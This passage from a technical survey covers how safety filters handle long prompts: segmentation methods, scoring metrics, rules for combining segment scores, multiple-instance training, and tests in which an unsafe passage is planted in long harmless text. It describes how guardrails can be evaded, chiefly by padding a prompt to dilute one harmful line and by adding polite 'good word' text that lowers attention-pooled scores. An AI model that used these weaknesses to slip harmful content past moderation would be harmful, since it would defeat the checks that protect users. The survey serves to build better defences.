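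Hearst tested TextTiling on 12 magazine articles in which seven readers had marked the paragraph breaks where the topic changed. A break counted as real if at least three readers chose it. With TextTiling's stricter cutoff, 71% of its cuts were real, and it found 59% of the real breaks. The average reader scored 83% and 71% on these two measures, and random cuts scored about 50% on both.

TextTiling takes very little compute compared with an encoder, since it only counts words, but it would probably not isolate the insulting line. The line is 20 tokens long, which is one sequence in a block of ten. Even if all the travel sequences used identical words, the insulting sequence would lower the similarity only from 1 to 0.994, which is far too little to stand out in real text. The rule about distance between cuts also makes every segment at least 60 tokens long, so the line could never be more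 than a third of its segment. Hearst made these choices deliberately to find major changes of subject, and treated short digressions as a source of error, whereas a safety filter needs to find them.

A newer version of this method uses sentence embeddings instead of word counts. It embeds each sentence, compares it with the next, and cuts wherever the similarity falls below a threshold. Because it compares single sentences instead of 200-token blocks, one odd sentence can cause a sharp drop in similarity on each side. In the earlier example, travel sentences had a similarity of 0.7 with each other and 0.2 with the insulting line, so a threshold between those values would cut just before and after the line.

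The threshold is hard to choose, however. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) used 0.75 and noted that the same text may be cut differently with different encoders. The difference could be large, since Gao and colleagues found that pairs of sentences from one collection had an average similarity of 0.77 with gte-large and 0.16 with all-mpnet-base-v2. A threshold of 0.75 would often leave unrelated sentences joined with the first encoder and would cut between most sentences with the second. Some systems therefore set the threshold relative to the other similarities in the same text.

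This method also makes the encoder process the whole prompt at least twice, once to find the cuts and once to embed the finished segments. For a 6,000-token prompt, that is at least 12,000 tokens, compared with 7,920 for the windows that overlap by 64 tokens.

### How to score a segmenter

Counting exact matches between a segmenter's cuts and the true ones is too harsh, because a cut one sentence away from the right place counts the same as one twenty sentences away. Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty developed the usual alternative, P_k, and introduced an early version in *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models* (1997). P_k takes every pair of sentences k apart, where k is half the average true segment length, and checks whether both fall in the same segment. The score is the fraction of pairs for which the segmenter's cuts and the true cuts give different answers, so 0 is perfect and random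 cuts score around 0.5.

Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, showed that P_k treats errors unevenly. In their simulations, missing half of the true cuts gave a score of 0.245, while adding the same number of false cuts gave only 0.128. Their replacement, WindowDiff, compares the number of cuts between the two ends of the probe:

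WindowDiff = (positions where the two numbers of cuts differ) / (N − k)

N is the number of sentences. It scored those two kinds of error at 0.245 and 0.240.

In a text of 12 sentences with one true cut, after sentence 6, k is 3 and the probe has nine positions. The measures' scores differ most for a segmenter that finds the true cut but adds a false one next to it.

| Segmenter's cuts | P_k | WindowDiff |
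|---|---|---|
| after sentence 6 | 0 | 0 |
| after sentence 7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| after sentences 6 and 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both measures average over the whole text, so they are poorly suited to safety filtering. For example, a text might have 100 sentences on ten topics, ten sentences each, with one abusive sentence in the middle of the fifth topic. A segmenter that finds every change of topic but doesn't separate the abusive sentence gets 0.05 on both measures, an excellent score. A better measure for safety filtering would be the share of its segment that each unsafe passage occupies.

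### Learned boundaries

A network can learn where to cut from examples where people put boundaries, instead of looking for drops in similarity. In *Text Segmentation as a Supervised Learning Task*, Koshorek, Cohen and colleagues (2018) built a training set from 727,746 English Wikipedia articles, using the section headings as the true cuts. In their model, a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item, turns the words of each sentence into a vector. A second network reads these vectors in order and gives each sentence a probability of being the last in its segment. The model cuts wherever this probability exceeds a threshold tuned on separate articles.

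On 50 test articles, the model's P_k was 0.18, compared with 0.15 for human annotators and 0.53 for random cuts. GraphSeg, an earlier method that links similar sentences in a graph, scored 0.64, worse than random cuts. But GraphSeg did much better than the model on a standard set of artificial documents made by joining unrelated passages, scoring 0.06 to 0.07 compared with 0.26. Koshorek and colleagues explain that two documents on different topics are much easier to tell apart by their words than two sections of one document.

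The model took 1.6 seconds per article on a laptop processor, and its running time grows in proportion to the text's length. For a safety filter, the larger problem is the training data. Koshorek and colleagues removed all single-sentence sections and trained only on top-level sections, which average almost 14 sentences. The training data contained no one-line segments, so the model is unlikely to put cuts on both sides of the insulting line.

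A language model can also segment a prompt by writing out each segment, but copying the whole text is slow and may change the wording. *BoundRL* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the model write only a label and the first few tokens of each segment. Software then finds where each segment starts by searching the original text for the first match after the start of the previous segment. Each segment runs until the next one starts. On synthetic prompts, this took an average of 119 output tokens, compared with 1,170 for copying the full text.

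Prompts are hard to segment because many contain code, tables or placeholders, which aren't written in normal sentences. Li and colleagues collected 15,132 prompts written by a language model and 197 real templates from LangChain Hub, a site where developers share prompts. Both kinds average about 900 tokens. Annotators cut each prompt into segments and labelled each segment as an instruction, example, context, question or output format.

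The models first learned from these annotations in the ordinary way, by predicting the annotated tokens. This penalises a model for a correct boundary if it writes, say, three opening tokens where the annotation has five. Li and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewards the finished segmentation:

reward = R × (E + F) / 2

R is the proportion of the prompt that the segments recover, E is the score for segments whose text and label both match the annotation exactly, and F is the score for labelling each character correctly. To keep the model from converging on mediocre answers, the training program takes one of the model's middling attempts, changes a label or moves a boundary by one word, and trains on the improved version. This step added about half a point to the average score.

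| Method | Exact match, synthetic prompts | Exact match, real prompts | P_k, real prompts | Text recovered, real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundRL, 4 billion parameters | 78.3% | 52.4% | 0.10 | 94.1% |
| BoundRL, 1.7 billion parameters | 77.3% | 47.3% | 0.12 | 90.6% |
| ModernBERT encoder labelling every token | 57.3% | 19.4% | 0.16 | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet copying each segment | 22.1% | 13.8% | 0.18 | 80.3% |
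| Best possible result using whole sentences | 2.7% | 5.2% | 0.19 | 100% |

Claude 4 Sonnet, a large model from 2025, worked from instructions and one example, without the special training. The whole-sentence result uses the true labels, so it is an upper limit for any method that cuts only at sentence ends. The sentence-splitting software often merged half of a block of JSON, a structured data format, with the instruction before it.

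For a safety filter, coverage matters more than exact matches. The 4-billion-parameter model left 5.9% of the text in real prompts outside every segment, because the software discards any segment whose opening tokens it cannot find. That is slightly more than the insulting line's share of the itinerary. A filter built on such a segmenter should therefore also classify the leftover text.

The labels divide a prompt by function, which may or may not separate the unsafe part. The travel plans would count as context and the line about the sister as an instruction, so BoundRL might well separate them. But Li and colleagues had annotators merge neighbouring passages with the same label, so a list of ten instructions with one harmful item would become a single segment. The smaller BoundRL model has about fifty times as many parameters as the encoder in Reflex-Guard, so using it would remove much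 of the speed advantage of a light filter.

### Do content-based cuts beat fixed windows?

Cutting at topic boundaries may not help much. In 1993, Hearst and Plaunt found that searching passages gave better results than searching whole documents, but that topic segments were not significantly better than arbitrary blocks of about the same length.

Qu, Bao and Tu (2024), in *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?*, repeated the comparison with sentence embeddings. Their fixed-size method groups a set number of sentences. The breakpoint method cuts between neighbouring sentences whose embeddings are far apart. A third method clusters similar sentences even when they are not adjacent. Its groups are therefore not segments in the usual sense, but it might help reassemble a request scattered through a prompt. Most documents in the standard test collections are too short to need cutting,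 so for six of their ten collections Qu and colleagues joined unrelated short documents into ones of about 100 sentences. The table gives F1 scores on some of the ten collections for finding the right documents with the top five segments.

| Collection | Documents | Fixed size | Breakpoints | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRACL | joined | 69.5 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Natural Questions | joined | 43.8 | 63.9 | 41.0 |
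| SciFact | joined | 35.3 | 36.3 | 35.7 |
| HotpotQA | natural | 90.6 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| MS MARCO | natural | 93.6 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| ConditionalQA | natural | 68.1 | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Qasper | natural | 91.0 | 89.3 | 90.8 |

Fixed-size segments did best on all four natural collections, and breakpoints did much better than them only on joined documents made from very short texts. On the task of finding specific evidence sentences, the methods differed by less than two points. Qu and colleagues conclude that breakpoints are not worth the extra computation, since real documents are rarely as varied as the joined ones.

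For prompt filtering, the result on joined documents deserves more weight, because a prompt into which a user has pasted an email, a spreadsheet and a news article is very like a joined document. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) likewise suggests that cuts by content may suit news digests and meeting notes, where the subject changes abruptly. Neither kind of document represents a travel plan that contains a single hostile sentence.

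Later search tests mostly support the simple methods. Caspari and colleagues compared eight ways of cutting on two large collections with three encoders. Their plain windows were 512 tokens long and overlapped by 25 tokens. Cutting where the similarity between sentences dropped found fewer relevant documents than plain windows in all twelve tabulated combinations of encoder, collection and size. With one encoder, on a million web documents, the share of relevant documents found in the top 100 results fell from 57% to 48%. This method was also much slower. But adding a document's title or summary to each segment often helped.

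*Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that fixed-size cutting was by far the fastest method and competitive with more complex ones, although GraphSeg was among the most accurate. On English articles, *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* measured evidence recall of 96.7% for fixed-size cutting and 96.8% for a method that tries larger natural breaks before smaller ones.

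*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), however, cites a comparison of 36 methods in which groups of paragraphs scored about 0.46 on a measure of search quality, while windows of a fixed number of characters scored less than 0.25. Those windows could split words, which may explain part of the gap. According to the same review, the best segment length depends on the task, and changing the length can have opposite effects with different encoders.

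Almost all of these tests measure search, where one good segment is enough to find a document and a bad cut elsewhere does no harm. A safety filter fails if a single unsafe passage is diluted or split. Slow methods are also a bigger problem for a filter, which must cut every prompt as it arrives, than for a search engine, which cuts each document once, in advance. And the insulting line would make up 4% of a 512-token segment, a reasonable size for search, which is slightly less than its share of the uncut itinerary. None of the comparisons involved training a safety classifier on the segments, so they give no direct evidence on which way of cutting catches the most unsafe passages.

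## Turning segment scores into one verdict

A filter that classifies a prompt by segments gives each segment a score, but it has to block or pass the prompt as a whole. It combines the scores with a formula called an aggregation rule. A poor rule can cancel the benefit of splitting the prompt. For example, if the filter isolates the insulting line and then averages its score with those of the travel plans, the line affects the verdict as little as it did in the uncut itinerary.

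### Five rules on one prompt

Suppose the filter cuts the itinerary into ten segments with the following scores, where the 0.85 belongs to the segment with the insulting line:

0.05, 0.03, 0.08, 0.04, 0.06, 0.85, 0.05, 0.10, 0.03, 0.06

The filter blocks a prompt whose combined score is above 0.5. In the formulas, n is the number of segments and pₖ is the score of segment k.

| Rule | Formula | Combined score | Verdict |
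|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest pₖ | 0.85 | block |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 0.91 | block |
| Mean of the top two | (largest + second largest) / 2 | 0.48 | pass |
| Mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.14 | pass |
| Learned attention weights | a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ | 0.24 or 0.74 | depends on the weights |

Taking the maximum segment score means blocking the prompt if any segment scores above the threshold. Averaging the top two scores makes a single misread segment less likely to block a safe prompt, but it also passes a prompt with a single unsafe segment unless that segment scores close to 1. Averaging works better when windows overlap heavily, because a short unsafe passage then often lies in two windows and produces two high scores.

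Noisy-or treats each score as the probability that its segment is unsafe and calculates the probability that at least one of them is, assuming independence. Small scores add up under this rule. If another travel segment scoring 0.05 replaced the insulting one, the combined score would still be 0.43. With thirteen such harmless segments, the combined score would typically exceed 0.5, and with fifty it would reach 0.94.

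With attention, a small network computes a relevance number uₖ for each segment, and the weights are

aₖ = e^uₖ / (e^u₁ + e^u₂ + … + e^uₙ)

If the network gives the insulting segment a relevance of 4 and the others 0, that segment gets 86% of the weight and the combined score is 0.74. With a relevance of 1, it gets 23% and the prompt passes at 0.24. The weights add up to 1, so every other segment takes some weight from the insulting one. In a prompt of fifty segments, a relevance of 4 would give it only 53% of the weight, and the combined score would fall to 0.47. To avoid this dilution, Kramár and colleagues designed some of their probes to use the single highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average.

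### Which rule fits which label

The maximum segment score suits a check for unsafe content, because a prompt contains something unsafe if any one of its segments does. An average is better for checking whether a prompt is mainly about one topic, since that depends on most of the prompt, for example when a bank's chatbot should turn away requests that aren't about banking.

The choice between the maximum and the mean can matter a lot. Suppose each prompt has fifty segments, and the raw scores of safe segments are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rule's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If one segment is unsafe and scores 4 points higher on average, the maximum catches 68% of such prompts and the mean catches 4%. If half of the segments are unsafe but each scores only 1 point higher on average, the maximum catches 13% and the mean catches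 89%.

In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) found a similar divide on real text. Their classifier cuts a long text into overlapping excerpts and bases its verdict on the highest-scoring excerpt for each class. On collections of celebrities' tweets, it predicted gender better than the best earlier system (F1 of 0.78 against 0.73) but was worse at predicting how famous the author was (0.43 against 0.55). A phrase such as "my husband" can suggest a person's gender on its own. Cadigan and colleagues presume that no single excerpt reveals fame in the same way.

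### More segments, more false alarms

Under the maximum rule, a harmless prompt passes only if the classifier gets every segment right. If it wrongly flags a share f of safe segments and its errors are independent, the false-positive rate for a prompt of n segments is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1%, that is 9.6% for 10 segments and 39.5% for 50. To hold F at a chosen level, the operator has to lower the rate per segment to

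f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

For 50 segments and a target of 1% per prompt, f is about 0.02%. The next table shows the loss in recall under the same model as before, with one unsafe segment that scores 4 points higher than the safe ones. The last row corresponds to a 6,000-token prompt cut into sentences.

| Segments | Harmless prompts flagged at 1% per segment | Rate per segment needed for 1% per prompt | Threshold needed | Recall at that threshold |
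|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.020% | 3.54 | 68% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.0034% | 3.99 | 51% |

The threshold rises slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n. Barnfield and colleagues found the same slow growth in the signal that attention pooling needs. A user can still exploit the rise by padding a prompt. Going from 10 segments to 300 lowers recall from 82% to 51%, so the higher threshold brings back a weaker form of dilution.

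Real errors are not independent. A classifier that mistakes crime fiction for threats will probably flag many segments of the same novel, and overlapping windows share part of their text. This concentrates false alarms in fewer prompts. Suppose half of the false alarms come from 1% of harmless prompts, in which the classifier flags every second segment, and the rest are spread evenly over the other prompts. With f still at 1%, the false-positive rate for 50-segment prompts is 23%, compared with 39.5% for independent errors. If all false alarms came from prompts in which the classifier flags every segment, the rate would be 1%.

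An operator who doesn't know how the errors are correlated can divide the target false-alarm rate per prompt by the number of segments. With n segments and a false-alarm rate of f per segment, the rate per prompt can't exceed n × f, so 0.02% per segment guarantees at most 1% for 50 segments. This is stricter than necessary when errors cluster, and it is hard to verify because it takes about 50,000 harmless segments to observe ten false alarms at a rate of 0.02%.

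A more direct method is to apply the maximum rule to complete harmless prompts and choose the threshold that flags the desired share of them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does this for a detector of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in web pages to hijack an AI agent that reads them. The detector takes the maximum score over overlapping 512-token windows, with a separate threshold for each version of a page (HTML, Markdown and a simplified outline for assistive software). HTML took 2.6 times as long to score as Markdown, presumably because it is longer and fills more windows, but the two had nearly the same false-positive rate, 0.83% and 0.88%.

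Recalibrating can also greatly reduce recall. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares ways of finding particular kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking, in a language model's internal vectors. When it took the maximum over 128-token segments and reset the thresholds so that at most 5% of 208 background documents exceeded them, one method's recall on backtracking fell by 31 percentage points. The verdicts of two other methods did not change. With 208 documents, the ten highest scores effectively determine the threshold, so this calibration is rough.

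A threshold chosen on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a security filter for language models that compares the highest segment score with one fixed threshold, however many segments there are. Every prompt in its test fitted into a single segment, so the measured false-positive rate does not apply to longer prompts. One probe by Kramár and colleagues adds up the highest token score from each of 20 learned detectors. With a threshold set on short prompts, it wrongly flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of very long ones. Their preferred probe, which takes the maximum over weighted averages of ten neighbouring tokens, wrongly flagged 1.2% of the very long ones.

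### Training with one label per prompt

A segment classifier needs labelled segments, but people usually label whole prompts. The easiest solution is to copy each prompt's label onto all of its segments. This works for safe prompts, but it mislabels most segments of a mixed prompt.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 safe prompts and 1,000 unsafe ones, each with ten segments, and every unsafe prompt contains exactly one unsafe segment. Copying each prompt's label to its segments mislabels 9,000 of the 19,000 harmless segments as unsafe. If harmless segments look alike in both kinds of prompt, a classifier that learns these proportions perfectly will score each of them at 0.47. It will still score the unsafe segments higher, but the harmless ones will fall just below a threshold of 0.5. With 2,000 unsafe prompts in the set, harmless segments would score 0.64 and the filter would block everything.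 Harmless segments may also differ between safe and unsafe prompts. If most threats in the training data sit inside pasted emails, the classifier will learn to treat emails as unsafe.

Developers who insert the unsafe passages themselves know where they are and can avoid the problem. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* trains on crops centred on the injected instructions, paired with the matching crops from a clean version of the page. For prompts collected from real users, the usual answer is multiple-instance learning, which trains on labels for groups of items. It calls the group a bag and the items instances, which here are the prompt and its segments. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write the standard assumption as

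Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

where Y is the label of the bag, yₖ is the unknown label of instance k, and 1 stands for unsafe. As Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, point out, the two labels carry different amounts of information. "Safe" applies to every segment, while "unsafe" means only that at least one segment is unsafe. The assumption therefore depends on careful annotators. If they overlook a hostile sentence in a long prompt and mark it safe, training teaches the classifier that the sentence is harmless.

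The most direct way to train under this assumption is to score every segment and compare only the highest score with the prompt's label. Training raises that score if the prompt is unsafe and lowers it if the prompt is safe. Scores for travel plans fall because travel plans also occur in safe prompts, while scores for insults rise because insults occur only in unsafe ones.

Choosing one segment also concentrates the learning on that segment. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) studied detectors of factual errors in language models' answers, where the error may lie in a few tokens. They proved that when only s of a text's T tokens are informative, max pooling gives a stronger training signal than mean pooling, by a factor proportional to T/s. If one token in fifty is informative, that suggests a signal about fifty times as strong. The proof assumes that the other tokens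 contribute nothing, which is only approximately true of real text.

Training normally stores intermediate results for every segment, so long texts need too much memory. Cadigan and colleagues avoided this by running the encoder twice. The first run scores all the segments without storing these results, and the second processes only the highest-scoring ones. The result is mathematically the same because the other segments don't affect the maximum. This allowed them to train on texts of nearly a million tokens.

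*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third approach. A classifier trained on bags relabels the instances in the positive bags, and an ordinary classifier then trains on all instances with their new labels.

### Attention pooling and its weakness

The maximum has drawbacks in training. If the classifier picks the wrong segment early on, training reinforces the mistake, and Ilse and colleagues warn that the training signal can vanish. They proposed attention pooling, which combines the segments' vectors h₁, …, hₙ instead of their scores:

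z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

The weights follow the formula given earlier, with the relevance of each segment computed as

uₖ = w · tanh(Vhₖ)

The model learns the matrix V and the vector w during training, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. A classifier then scores z. Every training step uses all segments, and the segment weights indicate which segments most influenced the verdict.

Ilse and colleagues tested this on microscope images of tissue, cut into small patches, with one label per image. The colon set has 100 images and the breast set 58.

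| Method | Accuracy, colon | Recall, colon | Accuracy, breast | Recall, breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of patch scores | 84.2% | 81.6% | 61.4% | 47.7% |
| Mean of patch scores | 77.2% | 71.0% | 67.2% | 51.5% |
| Mean of patch vectors | 86.0% | 80.4% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| Attention pooling | 90.4% | 85.5% | 74.5% | 71.5% |

Attention pooling had the best recall on both sets. The maximum did worse than the mean on the breast images, but the sets are so small that one breast image changes accuracy by almost two points. In a larger experiment, the methods had to recognise groups of handwritten digits that contain a 9. Attention pooling did clearly better with few training groups, but with enough of them all the methods did about equally well.

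Raff and Holt argue that attention pooling does not respect the assumption behind multiple-instance learning. They built artificial datasets with two signals, the true one and an easier one that breaks the assumption, and reversed the easier signal in the test data. Five prominent neural designs, including attention pooling, failed. These designs could learn to treat the absence of something as evidence for the positive class. An older design that takes the maximum of separate instance scores passed the basic test.

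When the classifier is a safety filter, attackers can exploit this weakness. Suppose the insulting segment has a raw score of +4, and the user adds a polite paragraph of a kind that appeared only in safe training prompts, with a raw score of −6. If attention gives each half the weight, the prompt scores −1 and passes. Raff and Holt compare this to "good word" attacks on antivirus software, in which attackers add harmless content to hide malicious code. Under the maximum rule, added text can't lower the combined score unless it changes the segment boundaries around the unsafe passage.

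### Segment verdicts learned from document labels

Product reviews offer the best evidence that a classifier can learn to judge sentences from document labels, because millions of reviews come with star ratings. In *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning*, Kotzias, Denil and colleagues (2014) inferred sentence ratings from the ratings of whole reviews. A later version of the method trains the classifier so that its sentence predictions average to the review's rating and similar sentences get similar scores.

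Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the plain average with a sum weighted by attention. Their network predicts the sentiment of each sentence, then adds up the predictions, giving more weight to important sentences. Unlike attention pooling, this combines the predictions, so every sentence gets its own verdict. They trained the network on about 335,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and 348,000 film reviews from IMDB, and tested it on about 1,000 sentences from each source that people had labelled negative, neutral or positive. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the three classes.

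| Method | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Review's predicted verdict copied onto every sentence | 55.3 | 48.5 |
| Classifier trained on labelled sentences | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| Review labels, sentences weighted equally | 51.8 | 45.7 |
| Review labels, attention weights | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Same, with sentence scores scaled by attention | 63.4 | 64.0 |

With equal weights, the network classified sentences worse than a baseline that gave each sentence its review's verdict. With attention, a few thousand labelled reviews were enough for it to beat a classifier trained directly on labelled sentences, although that classifier had only about 1,000 of them.

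In a separate test with only positive and negative sentences, Angelidis and Lapata's network classified 94.0% of Yelp sentences correctly, compared with 86.3% for the method of Kotzias and colleagues. Most of that gap came from the sentence vectors, since the older method's accuracy rose to 93.2% when it used the newer network's vectors.

Harm is harder to classify than sentiment. The reviews averaged 9 to 14 sentences, many of which expressed an opinion, so a rating reflects most of the text. But an "unsafe" label on a long prompt may be due to one sentence in three hundred.

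Multiple instance learning has been used for moderation before. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) mentions earlier work that helped advertisers avoid web pages about war, violence or pornography. Most of those pages covered several topics, and labelling their parts would have required human annotators.

Cadigan and colleagues provide a closer test. They trained their classifier, which uses 256-token windows, on stories averaging 3,370 tokens, each labelled only as a whole with any of 32 trigger warnings. On whole stories, its F1 score was 0.75 when pooled over all warnings, slightly above the previous best of 0.74, but only 0.37 when averaged over the warnings, which counts rare ones as much as common ones. Although it was trained without labelled passages, the classifier was also right about 70.9% of individual passages on subjects such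 as violence, racism and abduction, compared with 74.7% for Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger language model.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, apply the idea to a guardrail for models that handle both images and text. They argue that not every token in a harmful response is harmful, so they label the response as a whole and treat the tokens' internal vectors as instances. Their guardrail uses attention pooling with a penalty for spreading the weights too evenly. It departs from the standard assumption by treating a response as harmful only when enough of its tokens carry a harmful signal, which may suit responses that are harmful throughout better than prompts with one bad line. Li and Zhan report that it detected harm as well as existing guardrails did while blocking far fewer harmless requests. They attribute the improvement mainly to judging the model's response instead of the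 user's request, so it is hard to tell from this result how much multiple-instance learning contributed.

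## Tests with an unsafe passage planted in a long harmless text

The calculations so far assume scores and margins for a hypothetical filter. To test real filters, researchers insert a passage they know is unsafe into harmless texts of increasing length and check whether the filter still flags the result. They choose the passage, its position and the surrounding text, so they know exactly what share of the text is unsafe, which is rarely possible with user prompts. The method comes from research on search and question answering, where it is called "needle in a haystack". *LongEmbed* (2024), for example, inserts a fact at a random point in a long essay and tests whether an embedding search picks that essay out of 100 candidates.

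Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) applied the method to guardrails in *LongGuard*. They took user prompts and language model responses from 17 public safety benchmarks, which label each passage safe or unsafe. For filler, they cut English Wikipedia articles into pieces of at most 2,048 characters and discarded any piece that at least one of a group of guardrails marked as unsafe. They added filler to each passage to make texts of different lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The longest texts are roughly 42,000 to 56,000 tokens. The passage went at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Half of the texts used random filler and half used the pieces most similar to the passage. This gave 17,600 texts with an unsafe passage and 12,800 with a safe one.

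In this set, longer texts also have a smaller unsafe share, so a drop in recall could come from the length or the smaller share. Chen and colleagues therefore made a control set of 8,800 texts, each filled by repeating an unsafe passage. The unsafe share of these texts is 100% whether they have 256 words or 32,768.

### How much recall falls

The test covered 15 guardrails, all language models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Two of the models count twice, once in a strict and once in a loose setting. Mean recall on unsafe texts fell by 50 points as text length grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The guardrails differed widely, as these six show.

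| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
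| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |

Chen and colleagues report that average recall on safe texts fell by 1.3 points from the shortest length to the longest, but the figures in their table average to a rise of 1.3. The average change is small either way because recall rose for 11 of the 15 guardrails and fell for the other four. The 11 gained 7.9 points on average, as one would expect if harmless filler pushes every score towards "safe". For the four whose recall fell, the software could not read between 6.5% and 39.7% of answers at the longest length, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. WildGuard had the highest rate of unreadable answers, which explains part of its collapse.

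Recall fell much less in the control set, whose texts repeat the unsafe passage throughout. It dropped by 18 points there (from 85.4% to 67.5%), compared with 51 points (from 76.0% to 25.1%) on texts with one unsafe passage in harmless filler. These averages count each model once, in its strict setting if it has one. The 33-point difference is a fair estimate of the effect of dilution. Chen and colleagues attribute the other 18 points to length itself, for example to limits on how much text a model can take in. This split is approximate, because a text that repeats one paragraph hundreds of times is itself unusual.

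Grouping the texts by the share that was unsafe gives a similar result. When the unsafe passage made up at least half of the text, the guardrails caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% of the prompts and 33.6% of the responses. A linear classifier on averaged vectors would catch almost nothing at that share unless its threshold were exceptionally low.

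Some of the remaining recall is probably due to chance, though, because at 32,768 words the guardrails also flagged 13.6% of the texts whose passage was safe. The gap between the shares of unsafe and safe texts they flagged shrank from 62 percentage points at 256 words to 12 at 32,768. Unreadable answers make the gap look somewhat smaller than it is, because they count as errors on both kinds of text.

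### Position and surroundings

The guardrails found an unsafe passage in a prompt more easily at the very start or end than in between. The difference was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. In responses, passages were easiest to find at the start at every length, and the end lost its advantage in long texts.

Encoders mostly give extra weight only to the start of a text. In *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), the OpenAI text-embedding-3-large vector for a whole text had a similarity of 0.87 with the vector for its beginning, 0.75 with the middle and 0.73 with the end. An embedding classifier is therefore probably more likely to miss a harmful request at the end of a long prompt than one at the start, whereas the end is a good position for a guardrail language model, which gives its verdict right after reading the request.

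Position may also explain part of a more encouraging result. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models asked to classify each prompt. For the long attacks, they put harmful requests at the start or end of a prompt of around a million tokens, or just before the last block of code. The smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The larger models did slightly better on long attacks, with Flash missing 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones, and Pro missing 16% and 13%. The short and long attacks used different requests, so small differences mean little, but the results show that dilution is not inevitable for a language model that reads the whole text.

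The type of filler affects recall less than the position of the unsafe passage does. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler resembled the passage. They suggest that filler on the same topic keeps the guardrail sensitive to risk. Alternatively, a Wikipedia article about explosives may raise the score whether or not it surrounds a harmful request. The comparison covered only unsafe passages, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Between the shortest and longest texts, the mean recall of six guardrails still fell by 41 points with filler from real chatbot conversations, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia.

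### What happens inside the guardrail

A guardrail language model gives its verdict at the last token of its input, which collects information from the rest of the text through attention. For six guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the last token's attention that went to the unsafe passage. That share fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, while the filler's share grew. In the control set, which has no filler, the unsafe passage's share rose.

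Over the same range, a fixed-length passage's share of the text falls by a factor of 128. The guardrails' attention therefore offset most of the dilution, which a plain average cannot do, but the remaining loss was enough to change verdicts. The score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" shrank along with the attention, and in several guardrails it became negative for many unsafe texts. Attention, score difference and recall remained correlated after Chen and colleagues removed the effect of length, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.83. They note that this is consistent with a causal chain but does not prove one.

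Their stronger evidence is an experiment on texts of 8,192 words and more, in which they hid parts of the text from the model.

| What the guardrail could see | Texts flagged |
|---|---|
| Whole text | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe passage | 70.2% |
| Only filler, as many tokens as the passage | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler restored 22 points of recall, and the third row shows that a shorter input alone would not have done this. The guardrails still missed 30% of the passages with no filler around them, and no method of splitting the text can be expected to fix that. They also flagged 24% of the texts when only the filler was visible, so up to half of the flags on whole texts may have had little to do with the passage.

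A transformer computes attention in many parallel units called heads. In each guardrail, the 5% of heads that attended most to the unsafe passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. Largely the same heads attended most to the passage in the general-purpose models from which developers had built the guardrails, so safety training seems to have strengthened an existing ability to pick out relevant text. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the selected heads' attention to the passage by eight, recall rose by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had no such effect.

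### Cutting the planted texts into segments

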